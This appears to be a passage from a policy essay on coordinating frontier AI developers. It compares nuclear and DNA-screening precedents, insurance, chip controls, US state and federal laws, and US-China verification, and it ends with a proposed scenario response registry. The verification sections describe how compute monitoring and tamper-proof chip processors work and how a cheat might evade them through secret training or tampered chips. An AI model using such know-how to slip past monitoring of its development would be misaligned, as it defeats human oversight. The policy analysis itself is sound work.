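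AI developers would find this harder to copy. Most electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by showing one another how they worked. They also couldn't move a reactor abroad or run one in secret. Above all, INPO had no real outsiders, because nobody could run a reactor without a federal licence.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA online, and a terrorist might order pieces of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A customer they turn away can try a company outside the consortium, which may charge less because it doesn't pay for screening.

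In April 2024 the White House tried to extend screening to non-members through their customers. Researchers with federal grants would have to buy DNA from companies that declared they screened orders. A company that refused would lose those researchers as customers, and one that installed a screening system to keep them would probably use it for all its customers.

The condition was fragile because it rested on executive policy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and in early 2026 US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require it.

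Even full membership would not have stopped every dangerous order. In 2024 the MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, which, like open weights, let users bypass the supplier that would have checked them.

### Which of these methods would work on an AI developer?

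Members could offer outsiders early warnings and shared safety research, but these are worth little to a company that can build its own frontier model. Early access to members' models would be worth more, but an outsider could distill those models and catch up sooner.

Legal convenience is a safer benefit to offer. The European Union's AI Act applies to the most capable models sold in Europe, including open-weight ones. A voluntary code published in 2025 gives developers a simpler way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign despite this benefit, but it still has to obey the act.

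Governments could also require their agencies and contractors to buy AI only from developers that meet set standards. A DNA synthesis company usually screens all its orders the same way, but an AI company can sell the government a well-guarded service and also publish the same model's weights. A purchasing rule would therefore have to cover everything the developer releases, not just what the government buys.

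Researchers have developed insurance further for AI than any other part of the nuclear arrangement. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm overall. An insured company has less reason to be careful, but its insurer can inspect it, charge more for risky behaviour, fund safety research or refuse to cover it. Trout finds that insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, a description that fits attacks with hacking models well. The market already punishes a company for harming its customers, but it does little when the victims are strangers.

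Trout recommends compulsory insurance for a few major developers, limited to the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would all belong to one specialised mutual insurer, and none could meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that a company owns to insure only itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, although others funded the research.

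Such a mutual insurer could refuse to cover a developer that planned to publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. That developer couldn't lawfully operate in the country if insurance were compulsory, but would go without it if it were voluntary. The insurer also has little reason to be strict unless it expects to pay claims, and it may expect few because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. A shared levy like the nuclear operators' would solve this, because all developers would pay no matter which model was used. But it would make careful companies pay for harm caused by a careless outsider.

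Chips and cloud computing give governments more influence because every frontier developer needs both. Amodei's request to Washington covered chip sales to China and, according to Stan, chip-making equipment, smuggling and remote access, which lets Chinese developers use chips in data centres outside China.

These controls probably slow Chinese developers down, but they don't give China a reason to accept limits. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by joining, but Amodei would keep the controls during negotiations, which would leave China without chips even if it agreed to everything else. The controls also cost American chipmakers sales, whereas the Protocol's trade ban protected members' industries. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came out against a slowdown two days before the September essay.

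The following table gives a rough judgement of how well each method would work on two kinds of outsider.

| Method | American developer | Chinese developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | Strong if it sells to governments or large companies | Weak, since it has few such customers in the West |
| Compulsory insurance | Strong | Weak, unless it has a business in the country |
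| Liability | Moderate, since victims must identify the model | Weak, since damages are hard to collect |
| Control of chips and cloud computing | Strong | Moderate, and weaker as China makes better chips |
| Power to block a release | Strong before release | Can stop sales, but hardly downloads |

### What American law requires of a developer that joined nothing

A company can refuse every voluntary arrangement and still have legal duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois goes further than either, with what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

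Three federal proposals are stricter, but Congress had passed none of them by 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | Main duties | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
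| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus independent audits from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Admit government evaluators, accept more liability, obey any limit on the growth of capabilities | Yes |

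The state laws would require a company like Meta to explain its safety rules and report accidents, but they let it choose the rules. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The maximum fine there is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. An earlier version of New York's bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban from the final law.

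A developer below the revenue threshold has fewer duties. In California, if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, it must still publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need a full framework. Revenue is a poor guide to which developers need supervision, because a small company that publishes one very capable model could be more dangerous than a large one that restricts access.

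The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers harm that a model causes to third parties without its developer intending it. That fits the break-in at Hugging Face better than it fits a criminal who deliberately uses a downloaded model. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight developers stay as far behind in hacking capabilities as they are now, they would match today's frontier long before then.

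The federal government has already stopped models without any of these bills. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted compulsory tests for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and more power for the government to block models. Parekh says the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best models two days later for 20 days, and that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too. Officials can evidently act quickly against a company that sells access through its own servers. The episode is weaker evidence about open weights, and the two companies affected were among those already restricting their models.

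### Would a strict American rule move the frontier abroad?

The newsletter essay *America First* questions whether foreign companies would take the lead if a rule forced American ones to slow down, arguing that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model. An American developer that moved abroad to escape the rule would also need a great many chips, and the US government controls their export.

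Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. How much this would slow their progress in hacking is uncertain, since Zhipu's GLM-5.3 improved through post-training alone, although Zhipu may have used other models' answers in that training.

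Foreign developers would still catch up eventually. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The pause would gain 12 months if it also halved that company's speed. For it to gain five years, the company would have to slow to a tenth of its normal speed.

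Whether a domestic rule is enough therefore depends on how long the slowdown needs to last. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that an agreement with China is probably necessary because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research at once to show it is serious, then negotiate. If talks failed because China was determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. But if the goal is to give software companies six months to fix their products, a domestic rule could be enough without China's agreement.

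### What could the United States and China agree on?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government wanted a general AI slowdown in September 2026. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Trump wrote ten days before the two presidents' planned meeting that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Sam Altman had suggested that the two leaders could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

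Narrower agreements looked more likely. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks, and Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The meeting led to steps towards the incident hotline. Because each side decides what to report, a hotline requires almost no verification, but it also can't prevent a release.

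The table lists Amodei's possible agreements with China from most to least feasible. The order seems to depend more on how much each government would give up than on how easily the other could check compliance.

| Possible agreement | How a country might break it | What the other side would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a few uses, such as making biological weapons | A small laboratory uses an existing model | The laboratory's work, which a count of chips doesn't reveal |
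| Tests for hacking and biological risks before release | A developer skips the tests or hides the results | The model before its release |
| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | A developer trains or experiments in secret | What the chips in large data centres are doing |

A ban on biological weapons would be hard to verify, but each government has its own reason to enforce it at home. Governments can partly verify a testing agreement for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test one, as AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They would soon learn if a dangerous model had been released despite the agreement, but by then attackers would have it too. Foreigners also couldn't check models that China kept for its army.

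The speed limit would require the most inspection. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) separates the methods a country can use alone from those that require the other side's cooperation. A country can monitor electricity use and track chip shipments on its own, but it needs the other country's consent to put inspectors in that country's data centres.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that uses both. They want to prevent superintelligence, so their limits are much stricter than Amodei's. They would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Their coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000,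 outside monitored buildings.

That last rule could also limit hacking. If a model the size of Mythos Preview needs about 100 H100s, as Interconnects estimated, a criminal couldn't lawfully gather enough chips to run it privately. But smaller models will keep improving, so the rule would hold attackers back only for a while.

Inspectors might eventually rely partly on the chips themselves. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a small, tamper-proof processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had been doing. Each side would worry that the other had built in a secret way around it. One solution is to use two such processors, one designed and made by each side, and lock the chip whenever their outputs differ.

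Inspectors would also take some finished chips apart. If they examined one in every 1,000 at random and a cheat had tampered with n chips, the chance of finding at least one would be

**1 − (1 − 1/1000)^n**

Inspectors would have a 1% chance of catching someone who had tampered with ten chips, a 63% chance with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. Aarne and Petrie say that breaking rules on AI development would take many compromised chips, whereas copying a powerful model out of the system might take only one. Chip inspection is therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit on the pace of AI development than to keeping a finished hacking model from spreading.

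China would also need a reason to sign. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. Simon Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place, and they want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat would resemble the ozone treaty's trade ban if America also slowed its own development and lifted the pressure once China joined.

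Even a deal between the two leading countries would leave others outside it. Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years. They propose offering other countries security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, and threatening economic sanctions if that fails.

### What remains possible once weights are public?

Attackers still need somewhere to run the copies, and most will rent computing power or use a hosting company. Governments could require these providers to identify their customers and watch for signs of an attack. This would make attacks harder but not prevent them, since an attacker could use a foreign provider or a false name. Websites that distribute weights could also remove a model, which would stop some casual users but not anyone who knew where to find another copy.

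Defenders can run the model against their own code, and they know from AISI's tests roughly what attackers can now do. As with Glasswing, their main problem is fixing the flaws they find.

A government has more influence just before a model is published. A law could require a waiting period, like the two weeks Zhipu chose for GLM-5.3, during which major software companies and government testers have access to the model. Two weeks is too short to repair most flaws, but it would give defenders time to look for the most urgent ones. Only the Chinese government could enforce such a rule on a Chinese developer.

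### Response plans that need no universal membership

If someone will eventually release a dangerous model, others can at least decide in advance how to respond. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Companies and governments would then have some of the most important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

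Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

1. An independent panel writes a set of plausible emergencies.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan that names what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and contradictions, and suggests changes.
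4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios and better plans.

Suppose the scenario is an open-weight model that can reliably build exploits for web browsers. A browser company might plan to release patches as soon as they were ready instead of in its next scheduled update. A cloud company might plan to limit new customers' use of the model, and Anthropic might plan to give hospitals' software suppliers priority access to a stronger model. The registry could then reveal that the browser company was counting on help from a government agency that had planned for something else.

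The proposal's main advantage over a pause is that each plan would be useful even if the developer that released the model had filed nothing. Participants could see in the registry how others intended to respond, and Mengesha suggests that this transparency may improve coordination even without a binding commitment.

Companies might still file vague plans or ignore them when action became expensive. Mengesha would reward good plans with easier access to government contracts or public computing power. Participants could also post a bond and lose it if the event that triggers their plan occurred and they did nothing. The authority could keep the plans confidential, which matters for hacking because a detailed public plan would show attackers where defenders expected to be slow.

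The trigger is hard to choose. If it is too sensitive, companies will respond to false alarms and stop taking it seriously, and if it isn't sensitive enough, harm will build up unnoticed. A company may also dislike committing to a sacrifice before it knows the circumstances.

A developer's plan for responding to an outsider's release can even make that release more harmful. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without those safeguards. This keeps Anthropic from falling behind, but one developer's carelessness could then make others less careful. A better plan would have the company keep its safeguards and help defenders.

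Companies could have prepared for the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, since Stamos's April forecast gave them about six months to decide who would do what.
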